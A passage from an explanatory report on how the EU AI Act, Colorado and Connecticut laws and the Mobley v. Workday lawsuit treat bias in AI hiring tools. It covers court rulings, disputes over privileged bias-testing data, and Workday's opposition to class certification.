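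The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department found one problem where state auditors found 17.

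The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further, because it covers design, release and later use. It classes many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Before release, the provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent them, document the system and make human oversight possible. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. The provider must also monitor the released system, report serious incidents, and repair, disable, withdraw or recall it if it breaks the rules.

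Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. That is often too short to measure bias, because a lender may not yet know which borrowers repaid, or an employer which hires did well.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in areas such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies need to check the amended text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

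Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the act, then replaced it with SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, attributes the reasonable-care duty to Colorado's law without clearly separating the two acts, so companies shouldn't assume that the new act kept the duty.

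Under Connecticut's SB 5, according to Mills, employers have been unable since 1 October 2026 to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. This may change less than it seems, since American employers were already responsible for the effects of their selection methods. The law's treatment of testing could matter more, because the state's human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account. This gives employers a reason to test, though testing doesn't guarantee protection. Employers must also give fuller notice about their tools from October 2027.

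### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California against Workday tests whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for bias in it. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, includes the allegation that some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. Other applicants have since joined him. They accuse Workday of training its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) from Columbus' BIN 1230.

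| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Yes, in earlier complaints | No | Dismissed these claims in July 2024 |
| Does its software take part in hiring decisions? | It scores, sorts, ranks or screens applicants | Each employer's recruiters decide | Plausible allegation, no finding |
| Does the software disadvantage people over 40? | Yes | No evidence that it does | Plausible allegation, no finding |
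| Does the federal age-discrimination law protect job applicants in such cases? | Yes | No | Yes, in March 2026 |
| Can people over 40 bring their claims together? | Yes | No | Provisionally yes, in May 2025 |

In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but allowed the disparate-impact claims over its software to proceed. The standard was low, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Given how many of Mobley's applications were rejected, how quickly, and the alleged bias in the training data, the court found it plausible that something other than his qualifications was responsible.

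The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Such an order only means that potential members receive a notice about the case. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the applicants all share the question of whether the software has a disparate impact on older people, even if employers rely on it to different degrees. She left a closer look at the evidence for later. More than 15,000 people have joined.

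According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge also refused to let Workday immediately appeal her age-law ruling, which HR Dive had reported in March. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly develops and runs its tools there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. This matters to software companies that expect employers to bear all the responsibility.

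The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they need to prove bias, partly because of their own lawyers. In one order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the lawyers appeared not to have opened entire volumes of documents for months. They had also asked for customer data and bias test results, but never filed the further arguments that a magistrate judge requested.

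In May 2026, the plaintiffs suing Workday lost their requests for its bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data. The magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday says in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests didn't oblige it to disclose the data. She also ruled that Workday didn't have to produce the applicant data because it had no legal right to demand it from its customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. Companies may test more willingly if they can keep bad results secret, but job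 applicants and outside researchers then learn nothing from the tests.

The judge ordered Workday to hand over its own workforce reports, including the one on race and sex that the EEOC has since voted to stop requiring. Because Workday uses the same tools as its customers, the reports may show whether it knew of disparities among its own staff, but they can't show how the tools treated other companies' applicants.

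In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments. The company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features (Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch) on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

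Workday also contends that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. If so, many of them may not belong in the case. But applicants can't know which features an employer had switched on, so they depend on records held by Workday and its customers.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a fair objection to treating a long run of rejections as proof of bias, because most applications fail anyway. By the plaintiffs' own figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers. But the comparison doesn't show that the software is unbiased, because it relies on people who joined the case after being turned down. A better test would compare how older and younger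 applicants fared at the same employers before and after a feature was switched on.

That test needs applicants' ages, but Workday points out that the data from the case don't include them, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

The pymetrics audit gives some support to Workday's argument that every job is different, because disparities varied between positions. But the plaintiffs could analyse many positions separately and still present the results together.

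Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person will have to pursue the age claim alone, and one applicant's rejections are far too few to show how the software treats older people.
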